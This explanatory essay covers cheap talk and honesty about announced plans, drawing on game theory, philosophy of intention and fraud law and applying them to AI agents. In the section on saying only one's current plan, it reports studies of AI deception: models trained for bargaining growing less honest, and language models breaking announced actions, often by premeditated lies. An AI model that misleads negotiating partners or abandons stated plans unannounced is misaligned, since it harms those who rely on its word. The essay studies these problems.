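# When announcing one's current plan stays honest as incentives shift

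## Announcing a plan when words cost nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody, and cannot be checked when they are sent. A statement about one's own next move is usually cheap talk. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations where each party's result depends on what the others do, and since the early 1980s game theorists have studied how much a listener can learn from such messages. Their theory was about people and firms, but it is now also relevant to AI systems because developers build agents that tell people and each other what they intend to do before they do it.

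Two parties share a border, and one of them, the negotiator, tells the other, "I plan to support you." This is true, because the negotiator would send support if the conversation ended there. The partner believes it and moves its troops elsewhere. The negotiator then sees an open border, works out that it would gain more by attacking now than by supporting, and attacks. The partner has lost territory by acting on a statement that was true when the negotiator made it.

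A speaker announces a plan, and a listener hears it and then acts. The speaker's current plan is the action it would take if the talking stopped now. The question is how much the listener gains from knowing that the speaker always reports its current plan truthfully.

### How to read a payoff table

*Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the economics textbook CORE Econ, defines a game as a description of an interaction that lists the players, the strategies open to each, the order in which they choose, what each knows when choosing, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. In its example, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each plant either rice or cassava without consulting the other. If both plant the same crop, the glut lowers the price. Bala's land is also poor for cassava.

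| | Bala plants rice | Bala plants cassava |
|---|---|---|
| Anil plants rice | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Anil plants cassava | 6, 6 | 5, 2 |

Anil picks the row and Bala picks the column. The first number in a cell is Anil's payoff and the second is Bala's, so if Anil plants rice and Bala plants cassava, Anil gets 6 and Bala gets 3.

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. If Bala plants rice, Anil's best response is cassava (6 against 4). If Bala plants cassava, Anil's best response is rice (6 against 5). Bala does better with rice whatever Anil plants (4 against 3 in the top row, 6 against 2 in the bottom row).

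A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The only one here is for Anil to plant cassava and Bala to plant rice, since neither farmer would choose differently after seeing what the other did. CORE Econ treats a lone equilibrium like this as usually the most plausible prediction of what players will do. Other games, including nearly all games with talk, have several equilibria, and predicting one of them then requires some further reason to expect it over the rest.

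### Why free words can matter

Anil and Bala choose in silence. Letting them talk first could change the outcome even though words have no direct effect on payoffs, because people respond to words and their responses do affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, attribute the view that such talk adds nothing, since lying carries no direct penalty, to a verbal confusion. If the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, a mistake by a misinformed listener hurts the speaker too, so even someone who would lie without scruple has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin are equally unconvinced by the opposite view, common among economists, that communication reliably brings players to an efficient result.

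Their first example is about hiring. A company, Rayco, wants to employ Sally in one of two jobs. She knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco does not know, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. The demanding job needs high ability, and an able person would be bored in the undemanding one and do it badly. Sally's payoff comes first, then Rayco's:

| | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
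|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Unlike Anil, Sally does not choose her row, because it is a fact about her. Rayco's choice of column is the only move that affects anyone's payoff.

Without any conversation, Rayco compares the average it would get from each job. The demanding job yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5, while the undemanding job yields 0 or 3, an average of 1.5. So Rayco gives Sally the undemanding job, and she gets an average of 0.5 across the two abilities she might have.

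Now suppose Sally can tell Rayco her ability before it assigns the job. If Rayco believes what she says, lying gets her 0, while telling the truth gets her 2 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. She has no reason to lie in either case. Rayco can work this out, so it believes her and assigns the job accordingly. Rayco's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, and Sally's from 0.5 to 1.5.

Farrell and Rabin's second example changes a single number. Suppose the demanding job is better paid and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so that a low-ability Sally would get 2 from the demanding job instead of 0. Rayco would still get 0 from that placement, and the other three cells stay the same. Sally now wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so she will always say "my ability is high." Rayco therefore learns nothing from her claim, chooses by its average payoffs, and gives her the undemanding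 job.

A low-ability Sally gets the undemanding job and a payoff of 1, the same as if she had admitted her low ability. A high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of the 2 she could have had, and Rayco gets 0 from her instead of 1, because she would have claimed high ability even if hers were low. She cannot prove her ability by talk alone, but she might prove it by some expensive step that a less able candidate would not copy, such as a long education.

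The difference between the two examples has a compact general form, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for a graduate course at MIT, gives as follows. Write $\theta$ for the fact that the speaker knows, $a_R(\theta)$ for what the listener would do on knowing it, and $u_S$ for the speaker's payoff. If the listener has a single best action for each possible fact, an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything exists exactly when

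$$u_S(a_R(\theta),\theta) \ge u_S(a_R(\theta'),\theta) \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

The condition is that no speaker prefers the treatment the listener would give to a speaker with a different fact to report. In the first example it holds for both abilities, since the truth brings 2 rather than 0 for one and 1 rather than 0 for the other. In the second it fails for low ability, where the truth brings 1 and a lie would bring 2 if Rayco believed it. The condition depends on the speaker's incentives, not her character, and Farrell and Rabin say they are modelling a ruthless Sally. They note that real people seem to lie less than the theory suggests they should.

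### Babbling

Even in the friendly version of the hiring game, Rayco can ignore Sally in equilibrium. Suppose it always gives her the undemanding job, whatever she says. Her words then have no effect, so she loses nothing by saying things unrelated to her ability. And if what she says is unrelated to her ability, Rayco is right to ignore it. Each is playing a best response to the other, and game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium.

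The argument doesn't depend on Sally's particular payoffs, so it works for any cheap-talk game, and Wolitzky states it in that general form. Some games also have an informative equilibrium besides the babbling one. The first hiring example does, but in the second, where Sally always wants the same decision from Rayco, every equilibrium is uninformative.

Equilibrium does not determine what the words mean either. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and she would still get the right job as long as Rayco understood the code. Farrell and Rabin regard these variants as harmless, but they find the babbling equilibrium of the first example absurd, because two people who share a language start from the usual meaning of its words, not from the assumption that they are noise. The listener then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" The answer is reassuring in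 the first example, so Rayco should believe her, but it is not reassuring in the second.

This seems right for people who already share a language and some experience of its honest use. But the argument relies on how people actually treat words, which goes beyond the mathematics of equilibrium. On the mathematics alone, a listener who expects noise and ignores every announcement is making no mistake, so even a sincere speaker needs a listener who expects announcements to be meaningful.

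### Facts and plans

Sally's talk can change Rayco's beliefs and decision, but neither her talk nor Rayco's response can change her ability, which was settled before she spoke. A plan is less stable because the speaker chooses it and can choose again once the listener has reacted. In the games discussed here, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes, players cannot commit themselves to play the way they claim they will.

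Farrell and Rabin describe an announcement of intent as a two-stage process. It gives the listener information, and it also changes the speaker's own incentives, because the speaker now expects the listener to do something different. Often the change is welcome. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to has more reason to go there once she thinks the friend is on the way. In the border scene the change runs the other way, as a table with invented numbers makes plain. The negotiator's payoff comes first:

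| | Partner stays on guard | Partner lowers its guard |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator supports | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Negotiator attacks | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

While the partner is on guard, the negotiator does best by supporting, which gives it 2 rather than the 1 it would get by attacking. "I plan to support you" is then a correct report of its current plan. If the partner takes the report as a forecast, it does best by lowering its guard, which gives it 4 rather than 2. But once the partner's guard is down, the negotiator gets 5 from attacking and only 3 from supporting, so the announcement stays true only if the partner doesn't act on it.

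A partner that has seen the table will stay on guard, since that leaves it with 2 and lowering its guard leaves it with 0. Both parties then get 2. They would have had 3 and 4 if the negotiator had supported an unguarded partner, so the negotiator is also worse off for being unable to commit to its plan. A reputation for perfect truthfulness about its current plan would gain it nothing here, because the partner already believes the negotiator has that plan but doubts the negotiator will keep to it after the partner responds.

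Nothing like this arises in Sally's case. If Rayco had known for certain that she was truthful, its problem would have been solved, even in the second example. So an announced plan, unlike a claimed ability, has to be something the speaker would still want to carry out once the listener believed it. Researchers often treat the two kinds of message separately. The survey of laboratory experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim, for instance, covers messages about private information but not messages about intentions.

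### The proposal: say only what you currently plan

There is evidence that AI agents left to pursue their own payoff will not be truthful by default. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) found that training a language model to bargain for its own gain made it better at bargaining but less honest, whichever side it took, even though the training did not reward deception. The paper concludes that developers need some remedy, such as explicit training against deception, before they deploy such negotiators.

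Models without such training also often depart from announced plans. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play simple games with non-binding public announcements. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the figure cannot separate lies from changes of mind.

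A companion paper, *When Agents Lie* (2026), partly separates breaches planned before the announcement from those decided afterwards. Shi, Zhang and colleagues had each model write a private plan, make a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then act. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. The exception was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were premeditated, and in 27.9% of all trials it announced the action it had planned and then took a different one. The two patterns call for different remedies, though the private plans are also generated text and may not reflect what drove the choice.

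The remedy considered here is to train an agent so that what it says about its next action always matches its current plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this in Cicero, Meta's system for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero was built to condition its messages on the move it intended to play, and to recompute that intention with every message it sent or received. Such training targets the premeditated lie, since an agent that had learned the rule perfectly could not say "I plan to support you" while planning an attack. But the rule applies only at the moment of speaking. An agent could truthfully announce its support, see its partner lower its guard, then make a new plan and attack without breaking the rule.

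## Three meanings of honesty about a plan

The negotiator in the border scene reported its plan truthfully and then attacked. Whether that was dishonest depends on what "honest" requires of someone who announces a plan. Write $p(t)$ for the speaker's current plan at time $t$, $m(t)$ for the plan it announces at that time, and $a$ for the action it finally takes. There are three standards the announcement might have to meet:

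- It is *sincere* if $m(t) = p(t)$.
- It is *corrected* if the speaker reports every later change of plan while the listener can still react.
- It is *kept* if $a = m(t)$.

None of these standards implies another, as three versions of the border scene prove. Each version meets one standard and fails the other two. In all of them, the negotiator begins by saying, "I plan to support you."

| What the negotiator does | Sincere | Corrected | Kept |
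|---|---|---|---|
| Means it, sees the border open, attacks without warning | yes | no | no |
| Plans to attack from the start, and attacks | no | yes | no |
| Plans to attack, finds the partner still on guard, supports it after all | no | no | yes |

The liar who ends up supporting its partner told a lie that came true by accident. It had expected an open border and dropped its attack when it found the border guarded. It fails the test for correction because it never reports the change of plan, though this omission doesn't harm the partner.

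The liar who attacks as planned passes the test for correction only because its plan never changed, so it had nothing to report. The negotiator could also pass less trivially by lying about its support, later deciding to keep its troops at home, and saying so in time. In both cases, correction is of little use to a listener who can't assume that the first announcement was sincere.

Sincerity and correction together come close to keeping one's word. If the first announcement matches the plan, and every change reaches the listener in time, then the last announcement the listener could act on also matches the plan. Any later change would break the correction standard even if the speaker announced it, because the listener could no longer act on the news. So a speaker that meets both standards and does what it plans always keeps its latest word, though perhaps not its first. If the partner's troops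 couldn't have got back to the border in time, the negotiator would have had to stick to its plan, because a warning would not have been enough.

The same distinctions apply in ordinary life. If a man agrees to rent a flat with a friend when he has already signed for another place, just to avoid an awkward conversation, he is lying. In another case, he means it when he agrees, but a week later an employer in a distant town offers him his dream job. If he rings his friend that evening to pull out, he has gone back on the plan, but few people would call him dishonest. If he takes the job and says nothing for weeks, many would, even though everything he said was true when he said it. His silence harms his friend as much as the lie would have, because she keeps turning down other flatmates.

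### How firm a plan has to be

A current plan, as defined so far, is whatever the speaker would do if the talking stopped now. Cicero's designers defined its "intent" similarly, as the moves it would most likely make if no more messages followed. A plan in this sense can change every few seconds, but people usually mean something firmer when they say what they intend.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) argues that people form intentions in advance, rather than deciding when the time comes, because deliberation takes time and effort and because they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. An intention that is constantly reconsidered neither saves deliberation nor helps with coordination, so Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration part of what an intention is. He is arguing against a remark by the philosopher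 of action Donald Davidson, who compared a present intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given one's current beliefs. An agent that replans after every message has, at most, intentions of Davidson's kind.

In one of Bratman's examples, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he were deciding from scratch, he might now choose the concert. But he has already fitted other plans around the theatre, and rethinking could disrupt them, so it can be reasonable just to go in. Usually he won't even weigh this, because habit determines when he reconsiders. Bratman judges such habits by their long-run benefits to the person, which include other people's trust. If you know that a friend rarely reconsiders a lunch date, you will make more effort to keep it.

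Bratman says a reasonable person will still reconsider a plan when dropping it would obviously be better, even after counting the effort of rethinking, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgment. The negotiator at the open border is in that position. Bratman's kind of intention would therefore not protect the partner here, though it would protect the partner from a negotiator that wavers over small matters.

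The temptation at the border is also foreseeable, which raises a harder problem. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, the money arrives by ten in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis or a side agreement that would punish you for not drinking.

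You know at midnight that by the afternoon the million will either be in your account or not. Drinking can't change that, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You might try to form the intention now and change your mind later, but Kavka replies that someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink, because you can't intend to do something while planning to abandon the intention. He explains the difficulty by treating intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. The million is a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink.

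According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention. Dissenters think a rational agent could form it and carry it out. David Gauthier, a dissenter quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, holds that it can be rational to commit oneself and from then on consider only actions compatible with the commitment, as long as one expects to do better that way than by making no commitment. The border game meets his condition, since the negotiator does better with a commitment that the partner trusts than with none. An agent that reasoned as Gauthier recommends could intend to support an unguarded partner, and say so sincerely, while knowing that it would gain more by attacking.

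Bratman rejects a similar proposal, Edward McClennen's "resolute choice". If a person follows a rule only for its good results and can see that breaking it this time would have better ones, sticking to it looks to Bratman like superstition. He makes a tentative exception for people designing an artificial planner. They can build in whatever policy for reconsidering plans works best over the long run, even a resolute one, because they are choosing a design and don't have to justify each act as it comes up. If he is right, whether an AI agent can sincerely intend to pass up a temptation it foresees depends partly on how its developers built it to replan.

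### When the speaker expects to change its mind

A negotiator that is not resolute may still be able to predict its own behaviour. If it knows that saying "I plan to support you" will make its partner less guarded, and that it will then attack, is the statement sincere?

The phrase "if the talking stopped now" doesn't specify whether the talking stops before or after the announcement takes effect, and the announcement's sincerity depends on which. If the talking stops just before, the negotiator would support its partner, so its announcement of support is sincere. If the talking stops just after, once the partner has believed the announcement, the negotiator would attack, so the announcement is insincere. On this second reading, "I plan to attack you" would also be insincere, because a partner that believed it would stay on guard, and the negotiator would then do best to support its partner.

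This negotiator could truthfully say that it will support a partner that stays on guard and attack one that doesn't. "I plan to support you" gives only the first half of that policy, which stops applying once the partner believes it and drops its guard. On Kavka's view, the negotiator doesn't intend to support an unguarded partner, because it already plans to attack one. Its report is then true only as a statement about what the negotiator would do if the partner didn't respond to the report.

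A stated intention can be true even if the speaker has some doubt about following through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses Paul Grice's observation that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", which suggests that intending to do something involves believing that one will. But the entry also cites Bratman's example of a man who intends to post his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe he will, because he knows how forgetful he is. It seems natural to say that he does intend to post them. However, he would fail by forgetting, whereas the negotiator would fail by changing its mind for reasons it can already see.

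In *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, the legal scholar Gregory Klass (2009) uses Bratman's theory to distinguish a plan's conditions by how the speaker treats them in her own planning. All plans have unspoken conditions. Someone who intends to go to a meeting, for example, doesn't intend to go if the organisers cancel it. Klass describes Jones, a coffee-shop owner who intends to buy the building next door, but only if she can get a construction loan. She treats the loan as an open question and plans accordingly, which makes it what Klass calls a foreground condition. If the loan falls through and she doesn't buy, she hasn't changed her mind, but she has if she pulls out because a Starbucks opens across the street, a possibility she had left out of her planning.

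A negotiator that assumes its partner will stay on guard, and is surprised when the partner doesn't, is like Jones with the Starbucks. It reported its plan and later changed it. But if the negotiator has already decided what it will do when its partner drops its guard, it is like Jones with the loan. When it attacks, it is following the plan it had all along, and it misled its partner by leaving out the condition.

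### Where fraud begins

Courts have ruled on omissions of this kind. In *Hillcrest Center v. Rone* (1997), which Klass discusses, the owner of a commercial building told a tenant that she intended to buy the lot next door for parking. She didn't disclose that she intended to buy it only if she could find a tenant for a new building there. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding of fraud.

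Lawyers call it promissory fraud when someone makes a promise she doesn't intend to keep. The doctrine rests on the idea that a person who makes a promise usually takes on an obligation and also conveys that she intends to meet it. Ayres and Klass (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, quote Lord Bowen, an English judge who wrote in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". So if she has no intention of performing, she misstates a fact on the day she promises. Ayres and Klass say that somebody who breaks a promise she once meant to keep may be a scoundrel, but breaking it doesn't make her a liar.

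Whether a promise is sincere depends on what the speaker plans when making it. The Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie* recounts *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a California case in which a man alleged that his employer had recruited him with a promise of a secure job while planning a merger that would eliminate the post. The court held that this was enough for a claim of promissory fraud. The same promise would have been sincere if the employer had thought of the merger only a year later.

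It is hard to prove what a promisor intended when she made a promise. In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, Ayres and Klass (2006) accept a broken promise as evidence of her intent, but never as conclusive evidence, because she may have changed her mind. They give more weight to signs such as a very short gap between promise and breach, a lack of any preparation, or a string of similar promises broken without excuse. Sometimes the defendant's own testimony provides the evidence. In a 1989 case that Ayres and Klass describe, Judge Richard Posner thought the defendant had most likely meant to set up a bonus scheme for a new employee and later dropped the idea. But the defendant testified that he had never intended to commit himself to the scheme, and Posner held that this was enough to support the jury's finding of fraud.

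Ayres and Klass argue that a speaker can commit fraud without breaking a promise. In their example, Leona contracts with Donald either to buy his land for $100,000 within a year or to pay him $5,000. She is building a shopping mall next door and has already decided not to buy. She only wants to keep the land away from a rival developer. At the end of the year she pays the $5,000, as agreed. She never said she intended to buy, but by taking the option she implied that she had not ruled it out. Donald charged her less because he thought there was a fair chance of a sale.

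Sincerity is an attractive meaning for "honest" because it depends only on what the speaker can know and control when she speaks, separates liars from people whose circumstances changed, and leaves everyone free to change their minds. But the listener has to live with what the speaker does later. Ayres and Klass acknowledge this in their 2006 work, writing that a stated intention matters to the listener only as a sign of how likely the speaker is to carry it out. They conclude that courts should presume it also conveys at least a 50% chance that she will. A negotiator that expects to attack would fail that test even if it really did intend to support when it spoke.

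### After a change of mind

English law also sometimes requires people to correct a stated plan that has changed. In June 2006 a landlord gave a business tenant notice to leave and described the building works he planned to carry out, and in August he repeated the plan. By about September, according to Russell-Cooke's *The LTA 1954 compensation for misrepresentation* (2010), he had changed his mind, apparently because of the cost. Estates Gazette notes that his original intention was genuine. But the tenant moved out believing the works were going ahead, and in *Inclusive Technology v Williamson* (2009) the Court of Appeal held the landlord liable for misrepresentation, as CMS Law-Now's *Misrepresenting development intentions* (2015) reports.

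One way to explain such a ruling is that a speaker keeps asserting a stated intention until she withdraws it. In *Windsor & District Housing Association v Hewitt*, a tenant had said that her son would move in as her carer. The district judge called her statement a continuing representation and held that it had later become false. The flatmate who keeps quiet about his new job does wrong in the same way. Liberman (2020) agrees with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that people have a moral duty not to let others rely on them to their detriment and then fail to follow through.

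Correction seems the best of the three standards for a listener who must act before the speaker does. But an agent that replans after every message may have to correct itself just as often, and a listener who gets ten revised plans in an hour can't build on any of them. So the standard works well only for speakers whose plans have some of the stability that Bratman describes. Correction can also remove whatever the speaker hoped to gain by changing course. If the negotiator had to announce its attack in time for the partner to return to the border, it would no longer gain by attacking and would do better to go on supporting. This helps the partner but gives the negotiator an obvious reason to stay silent.

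A listener can check whether a speaker kept its word by comparing what it said with what it did, without knowing its plans. Keeping its word is also what the listener hoped the speaker would do. But defining honesty as keeping one's word would wrongly count the liar whose attack fell through as honest and the flatmate who rang the same evening as dishonest. It would also turn every "I plan to" into "I promise to", which would give people who weren't sure of their plans good reason to stop sharing them.

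Britain's takeover rules use all three standards. They grew out of Kraft's £12bn takeover of Cadbury, which, as Sinclair recalls in *Post-offer intention statements*, led to a chocolate factory closure that employees had not expected. The Takeover Panel's *Panel Bulletin 7* (2024) quotes the rule that any intentions a bidder states for a company must be accurate at the time and made on reasonable grounds. A bidder that means what it says but has strong reason to expect to change its mind should fail the second requirement.

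Herbert Smith Freehills' *Bidder intention statements* explains that for 12 months after the takeover, the Panel expects the bidder either to act as it said it would or to announce that it is doing something else. A bidder can also choose to give a formal undertaking, which the Panel can enforce in court, though The In-House Lawyer's *State your intentions* found that only a handful had done so. Announcing a change of plan within those 12 months may still be useful to employees, but it comes too late for the shareholders who weighed the bidder's stated intentions when they decided to sell.

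## When an announced plan deserves belief

A listener can rarely check directly whether a speaker's announced plan is sincere, but she can often see what the speaker stands to gain. Game theorists have proposed two tests of an announced plan that need only the payoffs. An announcement is *self-committing* if the speaker would have a reason to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The economist Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a self-committing announcement is credible. Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an announcement must also be self-signalling to be credible.

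### Dinner and shared work

Farrell and Rabin, who gave the tests their names, begin with an easy case. Susan and Roberto want to eat together tonight in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station. If they meet at a good restaurant, each gets 3, and if they meet at the worse one, each gets 1. If they go to different restaurants, whoever is at a good one gets 0 and whoever is at the worse one gets −2. Before they set out, Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

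If Roberto believes Susan's announcement, he will go to Eatery 2. She then gets 3 by going there too and 0 or less by going anywhere else, so her announcement is self-committing. To check whether it is also self-signalling, Roberto can suppose that she is really going to Eatery 1. She would then want him there too, because they would each get 3 rather than 0, so she would not want to send him to Eatery 2.

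An announcement that passes both tests seems highly credible to Farrell and Rabin. If everyone knows that people believe such announcements, Susan can secure a payoff of 3 by naming a good restaurant. Even if everyone in town knew that friends who forgot to choose a place should meet at the station, talking could do better, because two friends who silently followed that custom would get only 1 each.

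The self-signalling test also works for private facts, such as Sally's ability in the hiring games. The self-committing test applies only to plans.

In the prisoner's dilemma, talk fares much worse. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work, with Susan's payoff first:

| | Roberto makes a high effort | Roberto makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
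| Susan makes a high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan makes a low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Suppose Susan says, "I will put in high effort." She gets one more from low effort than from high effort whatever Roberto does, so she has no reason to keep her word even if he believes her. If she plans to slack, she still wants him to work hard, because she then gets 8 rather than 6. Her announcement therefore fails both tests. Roberto would also do better by slacking even if he believed her.

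The negotiator's "I plan to support you" also fails both tests. If the partner believes the announcement, the negotiator does better by attacking than by keeping its word. And if the negotiator already plans to attack, it still benefits from being believed.

### Aumann's argument about the stag hunt

The two tests disagree about a game in which two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide what to hunt one morning. They can catch a stag only together. Either can catch rabbits alone, and does slightly better without competition. Artemis's payoff comes first:

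| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. If Artemis says "I plan to hunt stag" and Calliope believes her, Calliope will hunt stag, and Artemis then gets 9 by doing the same and 8 by going after rabbits. The announcement is therefore self-committing. Aumann's objection is that Artemis would want to make it in any case. Step by step, it runs as follows:

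1. If Artemis plans to hunt stag, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she gets 9 with help and 0 without.
2. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she gets 8 with the rabbits to herself and 7 with competition.
3. Announcing "stag" costs nothing, and if it has any effect, it makes Calliope more likely to hunt stag.
4. Artemis will therefore announce "stag" whatever she plans.
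5. An announcement that Artemis would make under either plan gives Calliope no help in telling which plan she has, so Calliope should choose as she would have done in silence.

Both hunters do best with the stag, but Artemis might still plan to hunt rabbits because she doubts that her announcement will persuade Calliope. Let $q$ be the probability she gives to Calliope hunting stag after the announcement. Hunting stag is then worth $9q$ to Artemis on average, and hunting rabbits is worth $8q + 7(1-q)$, or $7 + q$. The stag is the better choice only if $q$ is above 7/8. If $q$ is lower, she will hunt rabbits but still announce "stag" in case Calliope believes her and hunts stag.

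By the same calculation, Calliope should hunt stag only if she thinks the chance that Artemis will do so is above 7/8. If each hunter doubts the other, both will hunt rabbits and their doubts will prove correct. Confidence would be justified in the same way, since both would then hunt stag.

Farrell and Rabin accept the force of this argument but suspect that talk "will do a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag. Their guess about behaviour is compatible with the argument, though it doesn't rebut it. The argument shows that a hunter planning on rabbits would lie, but not how many hunters have that plan. If fewer than one in eight of those who announce "stag" are lying, Calliope should go after the stag. Step 4 would fail for a speaker known to report only its current plan, though the speaker could still change the plan afterwards.

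Farrell and Rabin find the same structure in price-fixing. One of two competing firms says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", meaning that both should keep output low for as long as neither cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, each does best by keeping to this arrangement when the other does, so the proposal is self-committing. It usually isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also gain if its rival kept output low for one period. By Aumann's reasoning, such talk shouldn't harm customers, but antitrust law treats it as dangerous, and Farrell and Rabin note that experiments generally support the law.

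### When the speaker always wants the same response

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, put both tests into symbols. Write $a_1$ for the speaker's action, $b_2(a_1)$ for the listener's best response to it, and $g_1$ for the speaker's payoff. An action $a_1$ is self-committing if

$$g_1(a_1, b_2(a_1)) > g_1(a_1', b_2(a_1)) \quad \text{for every other action } a_1'.$$

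A game is self-signalling for the speaker if

$$g_1(a_1, b_2(a_1)) > g_1(a_1, a_2) \quad \text{for every } a_1 \text{ and every } a_2 \text{ other than } b_2(a_1).$$

You check for self-commitment by holding the listener's response fixed and asking whether the speaker would rather do something else. For self-signalling, you hold the speaker's action fixed and ask whether she would rather the listener did something else. Self-signalling is demanding in this form because it has to hold for every action the speaker might take.

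Two features of a game can make an announcement pass one of these tests but fail the other. With *strategic complementarities*, each player has more reason to do more when the other does more. With *positive spillovers*, each player wants the other to do more, regardless of what she does herself. The stag hunt and bank runs have both features. A depositor has more reason to leave her money in a bank if other depositors leave theirs, but she wants them to leave it there even if she is about to withdraw her own. Complementarities can make a cooperative announcement self-committing, but positive spillovers always prevent a game from being self-signalling.

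Baliga and Morris give an example in which two firms each decide whether to buy new software. A firm that buys gets back 100 if the other buys too, and nothing otherwise. Each firm also gains or loses a small amount, $x$, whenever the other buys. Both firms know that Firm 2's cost is 90. Only Firm 1 knows its own cost, which is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5. If its cost is 110, buying can never pay.

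Without talk, neither firm invests. The most that Firm 2 can expect to gain from buying is

$$\tfrac{4}{5}(10) + \tfrac{1}{5}(-90) = -10.$$

Now suppose Firm 1 announces its cost first. If $x = -1$, perhaps because a partner's upgrade causes some inconvenience, a high-cost Firm 1 doesn't want Firm 2 to buy, so it has no reason to hide its cost. In one equilibrium, Firm 1 tells the truth and both firms invest whenever its cost is low, for a payoff of 9 each. Raising $x$ to 1 increases the payoff from joint investment to 11 each, but it also means that a high-cost Firm 1 gains 1 if Firm 2 buys. A high-cost Firm 1 would therefore claim a low cost, even though Firm 2 would lose 90 by buying. Firm 2 can no longer trust the claim, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium.

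The general result is that no communication occurs in equilibrium in a game where only the speaker has private information, the listener has two possible actions, and the speaker prefers the same one whatever her information and whatever she does herself. If one message made that action more likely than another message did, the speaker would always send it, so the listener could learn nothing from it.

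Baliga and Morris also give conditions under which the speaker can reveal everything. The game must be self-signalling, and the outcome that follows the truth must be the equilibrium the speaker likes best. If $x$ were −11 for Firm 1, it would get −1 when both firms invested and 0 when neither did. It would then claim a high cost even when its cost was low, although the self-signalling condition still held.

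This supports Aumann, with a qualification. The firm that lies in the investment game has high costs, which give it a fixed reason not to invest, and the listener knows that a fifth of firms are like that. If only one firm in twenty had high costs, Firm 2 could expect to gain from investing alongside the low-cost ones, and joint investment would be an equilibrium without any talk. The result that talk conveys no information also depends on the game's setup. Baliga and Morris construct examples in which talk conveys some information when the listener has a third action, or when both players have private information and both can speak.

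### Choosing before speaking, or speaking before choosing

Farrell (1988) found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses her move before her message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if she chooses the message first. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested both orders on students in Barcelona.

The students played ten rounds of a stag hunt with neutral labels, in groups of six, with anonymous partners who changed from round to round. In each pair, one player ticked a box on a slip of paper to tell the other which action she intended to take. Each player earned 90 pesetas if both hunted stag and 70 if both hunted rabbits. If only one hunted stag, she earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and her partner earned 80. Hunting stag therefore made sense only if a player thought her partner at least 2/3 likely to do the same in the mildest version,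 and at least 7/8 likely in the harshest.

Other groups played without messages. In another treatment, the speaker wrote down her action before she received the message slip, and everybody knew this. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with messages to find out whether students simply felt bound by what they had written.

| | Messages announcing the cooperative action | Cooperative choices, both players | Both cooperated after such a message |
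|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message first | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, action first | 82% | 47% | 46% |
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 35% | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma with messages | 79% | 10% | 1% |

When the message came first, speakers who announced "stag" went on to hunt it 94% of the time. That is above even the 7/8 that the harshest version required, so listeners were right to believe them. The size of the loss from hunting stag alone made almost no difference. A simple taste for keeping written promises cannot explain these results, since only 7 of the 71 speakers who announced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then cooperated.

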